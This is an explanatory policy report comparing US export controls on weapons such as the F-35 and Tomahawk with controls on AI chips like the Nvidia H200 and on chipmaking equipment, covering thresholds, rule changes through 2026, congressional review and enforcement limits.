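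Other versions of the rule cover more products but fewer buyers. The version for Huawei and certain other companies on the Entity List applies to many kinds of foreign-made items, including ordinary phone chips, if the maker used the listed American technology. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of this version.

BIS has no police in Taiwan, so it relies on the threat of penalties to deter violations. Deliberate violations of ECRA carry up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, the same maximum as for arms trafficking under the AECA. TSMC would fear losing access to American machines, parts and repairs even more. SMIC has much less to lose. It also uses American machines, so the advanced AI chips it makes for Huawei can be subject to the EAR too, and in May 2025 BIS warned companies around the world that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American rules. That warning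 may discourage a buyer in Malaysia, but it doesn't stop SMIC from delivering chips to a customer in Shenzhen.

### How the State Department controls a weapon

The AECA lets the president decide which products count as defense articles. These products make up the US Munitions List, whose 21 categories include missiles (Category IV) and aircraft (Category VIII). The State Department applies the list through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which also cover technical data and "defense services". An American engineer who teaches a foreign air force to repair a radar may therefore need approval, even without exporting any hardware.

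ITAR has no de minimis share, so a single controlled American part brings a whole foreign aircraft under American control. Lawyers call this the see-through rule. The chip rules have moved toward this approach. Under part of the November 2026 data center rule, a controlled American chip stays controlled after a foreign company builds it into something else, and Morrison Foerster uses the same term for that part.

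In the 2010s, the government moved many less sensitive military items, such as parts for military vehicles, from the Munitions List to a section of the Commerce list known as the "600 series". Congress can still have a role after such a move, because the AECA requires notice to Congress when exporters sell any "major defense equipment" in this series.

A foreign government can buy American weapons in two ways. In a foreign military sale, it signs an agreement with the US government, which buys the weapons from the manufacturer and delivers them with training and support. In a direct commercial sale, the manufacturer sells directly to the foreign government under a State Department license. Japan and Poland, for example, buy the F-35 through foreign military sales.

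The legal tests for exporting jets and missiles concern the particular country and what it will do with the weapons, whereas a chip exporter's license requirement often depends on the chip's performance and the location of the buyer's headquarters. Before a government-to-government arms sale, the president must find that supplying the country will strengthen American security and promote world peace. The buyer must also promise to use the weapons only for approved purposes, such as self-defense, and not to transfer them without American consent. For commercial licenses, the AECA requires officials to consider whether the export could contribute to an arms race, support terrorism or make a conflict more likely. These standards are vague, and presidents have rarely found them hard to meet.

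American officials check exported weapons after delivery. The Defense Department's Golden Sentry program monitors government-to-government sales, and for the most sensitive weapons its staff inspect storage sites and count items by serial number. The State Department's Blue Lantern program investigates a sample of commercial sales, before or after delivery. BIS also visits buyers, but its small overseas staff covers a vast trade and needs the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a company in China. F-35s are also much easier to count than thousands of identical chips in a locked server room.

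### What Congress can do about an arms sale

Section 36 of the AECA requires the president to notify Congress before a major sale goes ahead. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) sets out the notice periods and values:

| Buyer | Notice | Major defense equipment | Other defense articles and services |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel, New Zealand | 15 days | $25 million or more | $100 million or more |
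| Everyone else | 30 days | $14 million or more | $50 million or more |

Congress set the lower pair of thresholds in 1981 and has not raised them for inflation, so they now cover deals that are much smaller in real terms. A single F-35 costs more than $80 million, well above the threshold for any buyer.

During the notice period, Congress can stop the sale by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval. The president can veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so 34 senators are enough to uphold the veto. In the Senate, supporters of a resolution can force a vote on taking it out of committee. The AECA gives House members no such right, so a House committee can decline to act on a resolution.

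From 1974, Congress could block an arms sale by a majority vote in each chamber, and the president could not veto the decision. President Reagan nearly lost a sale of radar planes to Saudi Arabia in 1981, when the House voted 301 to 111 against it and the Senate supported him by 52 to 48. Two years later, the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that Congress cannot overrule the executive branch this way, and in 1986 Congress changed the AECA to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

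The new procedure had its first major test within months, when both chambers voted by large majorities against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia and Reagan vetoed the resolution. He dropped the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package, and the Senate then fell one vote short of overriding him. In 2019, President Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate again failed to override. On April 15, 2026, senators voted 63 to 36 against taking another disapproval resolution out of committee, according to LegiList (2026).

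The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2024) counts 298 resolutions of disapproval between 1974 and December 2024. No resolution has blocked a sale outright. Only one became law, in 1985, and it led Reagan to postpone a sale to Jordan.

This record understates Congress's influence, because most of the bargaining takes place before the formal notice. Since 1976, the executive branch has confidentially told the foreign affairs committees about major sales. The current process, called tiered review, gives the committees 20 to 40 days. Staff can ask for briefings during that time, and senior members can place a "hold" on a sale. The State Department generally waits until they lift it. A president has good reason to cooperate, since a public fight would embarrass the buyer and might lead Congress to tighten the law. Members can also use their control over funding. In 2016, after they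 objected to subsidizing eight F-16 fighters for Pakistan, the State Department told Pakistan to pay for the planes itself, and the offer expired.

A hold has no legal force, though. Khawam describes how the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel in February 2025 despite a hold.

The president can also skip the notice period by declaring that an emergency requires an immediate sale and giving Congress a detailed justification. Administrations of both parties have done this, for Ukraine and Israel among others, but the practice grew sharply during the 2026 war with Iran. In March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio used this power for a sale to Israel of nearly $660 million, and then for at least $16.5 billion in sales to the United Arab Emirates, Jordan and Kuwait, according to Responsible Statecraft. More emergency sales followed at the start of May. *US bypasses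 congressional review for military sales of $8.6b* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Express Tribune, put their value at over $8.6 billion, while Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, put it at over $25 billion.

Meeks also objected that only one of the deals included anything ready to ship (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks Calls Out Trump Admin for Abusing Emergency Authorities to Bypass Congress*). If he is right, waiting 30 days would have made little difference to the buyers, and the waivers mainly let the administration avoid a debate.

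Even after 30 days, Congress can pass an ordinary law to stop or change a sale until the weapons are delivered, which can take years for a new fighter jet. The president can veto that too, but doing so is harder if Congress attaches it to a spending bill he needs.

### Agreements with other countries

A ban works better if other suppliers join it. For missiles, suppliers coordinate through the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the United States and six allies founded in 1987 and which now has 35 members. Its strictest controls apply to rockets, cruise missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers. The founders chose 500 kilograms because a simple nuclear warhead weighs roughly that much, and 300 kilometers as a useful range in the regions where they feared a nuclear war. The guidelines call for a "strong presumption" of denial for these systems,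 whatever the buyer's purpose. Members judge smaller systems and most components case by case.

The regime is a political understanding, so each government makes its own export decisions. The United States has sold the Tomahawk cruise missile, which can fly more than 1,500 kilometers, to Britain, Australia and Japan. In 2020, the first Trump administration decided to treat some large, slow drones as if they were in the less restricted category, because the presumption of denial was causing American companies to lose sales to Chinese ones. The argument for moving the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review was much the same. The regime does not cover piloted aircraft such as the F-35, although the F-35 can carry a heavier load than a Tomahawk.

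The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. It is much weaker than its Cold War predecessor, CoCom, whose members could veto one another's exports. Wassenaar's 42 members agree on common lists and share some information about sales and refusals, but each decides for itself which exports to allow. Changing the lists requires consensus, so Russia, which is a member, can block changes. Neither China nor Taiwan belongs. The United States introduced the 3A090 controls on AI chips by itself in 2022, so other members have no duty under Wassenaar to copy them. This is one reason the United States relies so heavily on the foreign direct product rule.

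### China and the arms-embargo list

The United States stopped selling arms to China in June 1989, after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square. Congress put the suspension into law in February 1990. The president can lift it by reporting to Congress that doing so is in the national interest, but no president has resumed general arms sales. ITAR lists China among the countries for which the State Department's policy is to deny licenses.

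The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) draws Country Group D:5 from that State Department list, so it used an existing weapons list to define which countries' companies should not get AI chips. The list suits that purpose only loosely, because countries are put on it for many reasons, including civil wars and United Nations embargoes. Haiti and Somalia are in D:5 along with China and Russia, though neither is seen as an AI threat. Since January 2026, BIS has treated China more leniently than the rest of the group, reviewing applications to export H200s there case by case while keeping the presumption of denial for the other countries.

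Both an act of Congress and regulations ban the sale of fighter jets to China, while the limits on chips rest mainly on rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). An administration that wanted to sell China fighter jets would have to report to Congress and defend the decision in public, whereas BIS only had to publish a rule to open the way for sales of H200 chips.

The table compares the treatment of an F-35, a Tomahawk and an H200 as of December 2026.

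| | F-35 fighter | Tomahawk cruise missile | Nvidia H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding agency | State Department; the Defense Department runs the sale | State Department; the Defense Department runs the sale | BIS, after consulting State, Defense and Energy |
| Legal test | The sale must strengthen US security and promote world peace | The same, plus the missile regime's strong presumption of denial | The chip's performance, destination, user and use determine whether it needs a license and how BIS reviews the application |
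| Notice to Congress | 30 days, or 15 for NATO members and some other allies, unless the president declares an emergency | The same | None for individual licenses |
| Checks after delivery | Defense Department inspections and counts by serial number | The same | Occasional BIS visits, which in China need the government's cooperation |
| Policy toward China | Denial, under the arms embargo | Denial, under the arms embargo | Case-by-case review for exports from the United States that meet the January 2026 conditions; otherwise a presumption of denial |

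## Which chips may be sold to China, and how has the line moved?

Whether an American company may sell a chip to China depends mostly on a few numbers from the chip's specification sheet. As of early December 2026, Nvidia can sell its weaker graphics cards to most Chinese buyers without a license. It needs a license to sell the H200, and BIS reviews those applications case by case. It also needs one for the newer B200, but BIS reviews those applications with a presumption of denial. The line was much lower in October 2022, when BIS adopted a presumption of denial for the A100, which has less than a third of the H200's computing power.

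### How BIS measures a chip

BIS expresses a chip's computing power as its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps a second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Chipmakers count this as two operations when they advertise a chip's speed, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers, in bits. A chip's TPP is therefore its advertised speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length.

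Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the result is the same (624 × 8 = 4,992). If the formats give different results, the highest one counts. TPP excludes the doubled speed that companies advertise for models in which half the weights are zero.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor dies in square millimeters. Only dies with three-dimensional transistors count, which means roughly the 16-nanometer generation and later. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a die area of 826 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 6.0.

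The table applies both formulas to Nvidia's and AMD's published speeds. The densities of the B200 and the MI325X, AMD's rival to the H200, are approximate.

| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB a second) | Reaches the October 2023 thresholds? | Below the January 2026 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 6.0 | About 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
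| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | No | Yes |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | About 9 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | About 22 | 8,000 | Yes | No |

Two of these chips fall just below a limit. The H20's TPP is 1.3% below 2,400, the threshold at which the 2023 rule becomes much stricter, because Nvidia designed the chip to stay under it. The MI325X is 0.4% below the 2026 limit of 21,000, but AMD was already selling it when BIS chose that number. BIS has not explained its choice. It looks as if officials set the limit just above AMD's chip so that Nvidia would not be the only company to benefit.

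### October 2022: speed and connections

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives two main reasons for the first broad controls: China was using advanced computing for its military, including for planning, electronic warfare, and the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and AI to track its own citizens. The rule created the 3A090 entry for AI chips and set a presumption of denial for most applications to send them to China.

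A chip fell under 3A090 only if its processing score, an earlier version of TPP, was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 just met both thresholds. The data-rate threshold made some sense, because training a large model depends on fast links between chips.

Within weeks of the 2022 rule, Nvidia had produced a chip that fell below its limit on link speed. The A800 was an A100 with its links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and its arithmetic speed unchanged. In 2023, Nvidia made the H800 by slowing the H100's links from 900 to 400. Both chips could legally be sold to China without a license, so the rule made training there less convenient but did not keep out the computing power. DeepSeek later reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software written to work around the slow links.

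### October 2023: density

A year later, BIS dropped link speed as a test, according to the National Law Review. That change alone was enough to restrict the A800 and H800, since both score above 4,800. Officials nevertheless credited the new density threshold with restricting them, Export Compliance Daily reported. BIS also said the density threshold stops companies from buying many small data center chips that together match a restricted one.

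Suppose Nvidia had cut the A100 into three equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, and a Chinese company could simply have bought three times as many. But cutting up a chip does not change its density, which would still be about 6.0. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets these thresholds for data center chips:

| Level | TPP | Performance density |
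|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The three small chips would all fall in the upper level. The 2023 rule offered an exception for chips in the lower level. The exporter could notify BIS, which had 25 days to review the sale with other agencies. If they raised no objection, the exporter could ship.

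These thresholds left very little room for a powerful chip. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 stays out of the lower level only if its density is below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimeters of silicon. A lithography machine can print a single die of only about 860 square millimeters. In practice, a data center chip with one die had to stay under a TPP of 2,400, and even then it had to be large, because a density of 3.2 would bring it under the controls.

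The H20 fits into this gap. Nvidia used the same large die as in the H100 and disabled most of its arithmetic, which left about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. But the rule set no limit on memory, so Nvidia gave the H20 a memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. The extra bandwidth lets the H20 answer a single user slightly faster than the H100 can, so it is good for running large models even though it is poor for training them.

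BIS also exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centers, with a TPP below 4,800. It did not want the controls to cover more and more gaming cards as they improved. Nvidia's top gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, scored about 5,300, so the company made a slower version for China that scored about 4,700.

Each of these products was lawful and predictable, because engineers can design a chip to fit a published numerical limit. BIS could have set its limits far below anything useful, but that would have restricted many ordinary products. Its more serious mistake was to leave out a feature that mattered, which in 2023 was memory. In 2022, BIS had combined speed with the wrong feature, the links between chips, and Nvidia slowed those links to keep the computing speed.

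### The AI Diffusion Rule

The 2023 rule required licenses for about 40 more countries, partly to stop chips from reaching China through them, but most of the world could still buy freely. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before leaving office, and it extended licensing to nearly every country. The rule put few limits on 18 close allies and kept the presumption of denial for China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Most of the rest, including India and Poland, got a quota.

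BIS set the quotas in TPP. The standard national allowance for 2025 through 2027 was 790 million TPP, equivalent to about 50,000 H100 chips at 15,832 TPP each. Companies that met strict security standards could build more. The rule also put the first American export controls on the weights of the most capable closed AI models.

The rule changed little about direct sales to China. Its main purpose was to keep Chinese companies from getting computing power elsewhere and to keep most of the world's large AI data centers in the United States and allied countries.

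On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal it. It objected that the rule burdened companies and that the ranking offended friendly governments. The second objection was sound, since Poland is a NATO member and had done nothing to warrant a quota. But the administration had no replacement ready. BIS addressed the problem again in November 2026, with its rule on foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies.

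### The H20 ban and its reversal

By early 2025, the H20's strength in inference (running a trained model) mattered more than when Nvidia designed the chip. AI companies had begun selling "reasoning" models, which write out long workings before they answer, so inference took a larger share of all computing power.

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia in a letter that the H20 now needed a license for export to China. The letter also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. Nvidia said officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. AMD received similar instructions about its MI308. BIS can impose such a requirement on named companies by letter, without publishing a rule.

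In July, the administration changed its mind. Nvidia said officials had assured it they would grant licenses, and in August the company agreed to hand over 15% of the revenue from the sales. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to trade talks in which the United States wanted rare-earth magnets from China. He also argued that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology, and Sacks later made a similar argument for the H200.

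Between April and July, the United States came to need something from China, while the H20 chip and the risk of its reaching a supercomputer stayed the same. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the controls were negotiable, and they had little reason to be grateful for a chip that American officials described as inferior. After the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying it, Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

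### The H200 decision

After meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea that October, President Trump said they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, though not Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell models, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). On December 8, he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government.

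This was a far larger concession than allowing the H20. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP and 20% more memory bandwidth, and it can both train and run large models. It is also better than what Chinese companies can make. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that Chinese chips still had not matched it almost a year later. Sullivan's standard would have kept the H200 off the Chinese market, and the decision returned to the sliding scale he had rejected.

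BIS put the decision into a rule on January 15, 2026. The rule did not raise the thresholds that determine whether a chip needs a license. An H200 still needs one, as does an A100. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, however, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, provided that the exporter meets these conditions:

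- The company reports how many units it has shipped to American customers, gives the chip's detailed specifications and explains any change to them since launch.
- Its exports of the product to China and Macau do not exceed 50% of what it has shipped for use in the United States.
- The exports do not delay any American customer's order for any of the company's advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. They also do not take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
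- No military or military-intelligence user, weapons program or company on the Entity List receives the chips or gets remote access to them.
- The Chinese buyer describes how it screens its own customers and how it physically protects the chips.
- The exporter lists the intended remote users who are based in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose parent companies are.
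- A buyer that rents out computing power does not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to users the license does not name, unless BIS agrees. It also does not let barred parties use those models remotely.
- Before export, an independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States tests a sample from every shipment there and confirms the specifications.

Applications from exporters that cannot certify all of this remain subject to the presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the other agencies may refuse a license even to an exporter that certifies everything. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

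According to its summary, the rule also covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States in January 2026. The 50% cap would also keep Nvidia from exporting a chip designed only for China, as the A800 and the H20 were, because the cap is based on American sales and such a chip would have none. BIS thus blocked this strategy, which had weakened its two earlier rules, but it also allowed the sale of a much better chip.

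### What the cap allows

The operative text measures the cap in total TPP, counted from the day the product first went to American customers until the application date. Identical chips have the same TPP, so this is equivalent to counting units. The starting date matters more, because American companies had been buying H200s since 2024, and all of those purchases counted toward Nvidia's allowance from the first day.

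By one estimate, the cap allows a total of nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, which implies American shipments of about 1.8 million. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so the allowance would provide more computing power than the world's largest AI data center had in late May 2026. Chinese companies would need about 6 million H20s to get the same TPP. The allowance will probably grow slowly from here, since American buyers have switched to Blackwell chips and order fewer H200s.

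The cap guarantees that the United States has at least twice as many of any such chip as it sends to China, besides all the newer ones that China cannot buy. This is a sensible rule if the goal is to protect the American lead. But the ratio isn't based on how much computing power would be dangerous for China to have. A laboratory needs a certain amount to train a dangerous model, regardless of how much its rivals have, and several hundred thousand H200s are more than enough for any model that existed when BIS wrote the rule.

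The rule's protection for American buyers is also incomplete. It specifically protects foundry capacity, but high-bandwidth memory has been the scarcer input in 2026, and its makers are not foundries. Only the broader promise not to delay American orders covers memory, and that promise is hard to check because Nvidia decides which customer gets the next chip and what counts as a normal lead time.

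### Do the safeguards work?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) presents the official defense. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology" and that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen American technology companies and the developers around them. He is right that controls should evolve, because a fixed threshold of 4,800 will eventually catch ordinary computers. But this supports raising the limit gradually as chips become common, and the H200 was still among the best chips anyone could buy.

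The controlled conditions are the weaker part of the defense. The rule supports McGuire's objection that false certifications are hard to prove. BIS says it will routinely confirm "relevant elements" of the certifications by any methods it thinks appropriate, but the rule gives it no right to inspect a Chinese data center. The exporter collects most of the information from the buyer, and both want the sale to go through.

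The laboratory test is the most reliable condition and the least useful. According to the press release, it verifies a product's "performance and security," but under the rule, the laboratory checks only technical specifications, such as TPP and memory bandwidth. The test would catch a B200 sold as an H200, a fraud that Nvidia has little reason to attempt, but it can't show who will use the chip.

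The conditions on models could be the strictest of all if BIS applied them literally. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. If it trained one of those models on licensed H200s, publishing it would give the weights to users not named in any license. The operator of a popular chatbot also can't be sure that no army officer has an account. To comply, Chinese companies would have to change how they release AI, and it is hard to see how BIS would prove which chips had trained a particular model.

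BIS's original reasons for the controls in 2022 included concern about surveillance of Chinese citizens as well as about the army. None of the 2026 certifications deals specifically with surveillance, though the Entity List includes some Chinese police agencies.

BIS would have a better case if it used its discretion to approve only modest quantities for buyers with few military connections. The known approvals do not appear that strict, since they include Tencent, which is on the Pentagon's list.

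### How many H200s has China received?

Neither government publishes a total, so any estimate relies on news reports and Nvidia's accounts. In May 2026, Reuters reported that the United States had approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. ByteDance and Tencent had clearance for up to 100,000 chips each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. If all 10 companies had the same limit, the licenses would cover a million chips, slightly more than the estimated cap.

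Deliveries have been far smaller, mainly because Beijing restricts the imports. On July 14, Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. In early November, a source told Reuters that several large internet companies had each obtained about that many. This suggests that tens of thousands of licensed H200s had reached the mainland.

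Nvidia's accounts imply a somewhat higher figure. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips. Some may have gone only as far as Hong Kong, which American export rules treat as part of China but which has its own customs border.

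Two people told Reuters in November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. This is hard to reconcile with the accounts, because selling all of them for $2.4 billion would have brought Nvidia only $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of any plausible price. Nvidia may still own much of the stock, or the sources may have been counting something else. Although the sources are good, the figure is best treated as a rumor until better evidence appears.

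On November 17, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not say why. As of early December 2026, the January rule remains in force, so Nvidia may still apply to sell H200s to China, but it is not delivering any.

Chinese companies have also turned to chips below the export limits. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules. At list prices, the order is worth over $35 billion, almost 15 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales for the quarter. If the card complies because of the 2023 exemption for chips not meant for data centers, its TPP must be below 4,800. Three million such cards could have a combined TPP of up to 14.4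 billion, as much as about 900,000 H200s. They would be much worse at training large models, because graphics cards have slower memory and links. The exemption depends on how Nvidia designs and markets a card, not on where the buyer installs it, so a company can fill a data center with them. Nor are these cards subject to the density threshold, which was supposed to stop buyers from making up for weaker chips by buying more of them.

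## How are the machines that make chips controlled?

Limits on Nvidia's exports do not stop China from making its own AI chips, so the United States and its allies also restrict chipmaking equipment. Chip controls limit how much computing power China can buy now, while equipment controls limit how much Chinese factories can add in later years.

One machine can matter as much as a large shipment of chips. Suppose a deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine prints 200 wafers an hour, one layer at a time, and runs 80% of the time. It prints about 1.4 million layers a year. If each wafer needs 34 passes, the most that DUV requires at 7 nanometers, that is enough for about 41,000 wafers. At 20 working dies per wafer, the factory gets roughly 800,000 large AI dies, and the machine can do the same every year for a decade or more. (The factory also needs enough etching, deposition and inspection machines to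 keep up.)

Equipment bans work slowly, however, because a new production line can take a year or two to reach full output. A ban imposed today would not affect a model that a Chinese company plans to train next month.

### The ban on EUV machines

SMIC ordered an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine from ASML in 2018, and the Dutch government granted an export license. American officials lobbied against the sale, and in 2019 the Dutch let the license expire. They needed no new law, because EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar Arrangement's list of dual-use goods. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

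China still has DUV machines. The finest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure follows a simple formula:

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens focuses on the wafer, and k depends on the manufacturing process. The best DUV machines use immersion lithography, which puts a film of water between the lens and the wafer and raises the aperture to 1.35. With a k of 0.27, the result is 0.27 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 39 nanometers. An ordinary EUV machine has an aperture of 0.33, but its wavelength is so short that even a k of 0.32, which is easier to achieve, gives 13 nanometers.

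DUV needs extra passes to make finer features, and each one takes machine time and ruins some dies. If 99% of dies survive each pass, 91% survive nine passes and 71% survive 34. The passes must also line up to within a nanometer or two, an alignment called overlay.

Advanced chips can still be made without EUV. TSMC made its first 7-nanometer chips that way in 2018 and sold them at a profit. Making 5-nanometer chips without EUV takes even more passes, but a government willing to cover the losses can subsidize yields that would bankrupt a commercial foundry. The EUV ban therefore raises China's costs and limits its output. To stop production, the allies would have to restrict DUV as well.

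### October 2022: factories and people

The October 2022 rule on AI chips also covered equipment. It listed some advanced machines, but its most important equipment control concerned the factory that would receive the goods. An exporter needed a license to send anything subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), even an ordinary pump, to a Chinese factory that it knew was making any of these:

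- processors with three-dimensional transistors, or of the 16- or 14-nanometer generation or later
- DRAM memory with a half-pitch (half the distance between repeating lines) of 18 nanometers or less
- NAND flash memory, which stores data in phones and servers, with 128 or more layers

The rule also required a license for parts that Chinese companies would use to build chipmaking machines of their own.

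The restrictions on American citizens and residents took effect within days. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA pulled staff out of Chinese factories, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. Equipment makers often keep engineers at their customers' sites, so the factories lost expertise as well as deliveries.

Controls that depend on which factory will use a machine are hard to enforce. Many machines work on both older and advanced production lines, so a company can order one for an older line and move it to an advanced one. It can also buy the machine through a firm that is not on a restricted list. A countrywide control avoids these problems by banning a type of machine for every buyer in China, but it also blocks sales to factories that make chips for cars and washing machines.

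### The Netherlands and Japan

The American rule of October 2022 did not cover most Dutch and Japanese machines. The United States asked both governments to adopt their own controls, and they agreed in January 2023. Japan's controls took effect that July and do not name China. They require licenses for 23 types of equipment, including machines for cleaning, deposition, etching and inspection, unless the buyer is in one of about 40 friendly countries and territories.

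The Dutch controls followed in September 2023. They covered immersion DUV machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometers or better, which meant ASML's NXT:2000i and later models. They did not cover the older NXT:1980i, although it can also make 7-nanometer chips with enough passes.

Washington then restricted the 1980i. In October 2023, BIS claimed authority over immersion machines with an overlay between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometers if they were going to an advanced Chinese factory. It set the de minimis share for these machines at zero, so any controlled American part brought the whole Dutch machine under American law. The Dutch government, which had objected to American officials ruling on Dutch exports, took over licensing of these machines in September 2024.

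The delays gave Chinese buyers months of warning at each stage. In the first half of 2024, China accounted for nearly half of ASML's sales of new machines, partly because ASML was filling old orders and partly because customers were stocking up.

Differences between the three countries' rules remained. *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), by the Vandenberg Coalition, an American advocacy group that favors tighter controls, points out that China has imported hundreds of immersion DUV machines from the Netherlands. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying affiliate of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, shares Pottinger's complaint about looser Dutch and Japanese rules. When Lam Research has to refuse an order that Tokyo Electron can accept, the Chinese factory still gets its machine and the American company loses the sale. Both groups are campaigning for new legislation, but they are right about this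 gap.

### December 2024: more machines, and memory

On December 2, 2024, BIS added 24 types of equipment and three types of software to its controls, and put 140 more organizations on the Entity List, including several Chinese toolmakers. It also wrote two new foreign direct product rules, which extended American control to equipment that companies in South Korea, Singapore or Malaysia make with American technology. BIS exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, and left them to apply their own controls.

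The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A Chinese foundry that can make processor dies still needs memory stacks to go with them, and nearly all of these come from South Korean and American companies. BIS requires a license for any stack that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter of its area. A typical HBM3 stack, the generation used in Nvidia's H100, delivers about 800 gigabytes a second from around 110 square millimeters, or roughly 7 gigabytes a second per square millimeter. Every type of HBM in production at the time was above the limit.

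The memory rule covers stacks sold on their own, but generally not memory already mounted beside a processor, because BIS judges the finished chip by the processor's performance. Nvidia could therefore keep selling the H20, with its fast memory attached, until the government stopped those sales separately in April 2025. The memory rule was aimed at Huawei and other Chinese designers, who need memory to put beside their own processors.

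BIS had tightened its controls every year from October 2022, but according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, it made no substantive update under President Trump. That judgment predates the November 2026 rule on data centers, which did not cover chipmaking equipment.

### Repairs and parts

A lithography machine, unlike a chip, depends on its maker for as long as it runs. The laser in a DUV machine fires about 6,000 pulses a second, and its gas chamber wears out. Lenses degrade, stages drift out of alignment, and software needs updates. The Vandenberg Coalition says that China's immersion machines need constant servicing from ASML. Chinese engineers can handle routine maintenance, so "constant" may be an exaggeration, but they cannot easily replace a lens that only ASML's supplier knows how to make.

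A servicing ban can therefore reduce the output of machines that China already has, which a sales ban cannot do. The effect would be gradual, because the factory could use up its spare parts, take more from idle machines and accept worse overlay, which means fewer working chips. A servicing ban also has drawbacks for the allies. ASML's engineers see what their customers are doing, so once they leave, the allies know less about China's progress. Chinese companies also have a strong reason to learn to do the repairs themselves.

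Parts also matter because China is building its own machines, and its toolmakers still buy many of the hardest-to-make components abroad. Examples in an amendment that a member of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) drafted in June include electrostatic chucks (plates that hold a wafer in place with electric charge), DUV light sources, optics, lasers and the radio-frequency generators that power etching machines. The amendment would have had officials look for equipment and components that no "country of concern" makes in large quantities at comparable quality. That test is sensible because banning a part that China can't make may hold up an entire machine, while banning one it already makes well only shifts business to a Chinese supplier. But the list needs frequent revision, because China will try hardest to make whatever is on it.

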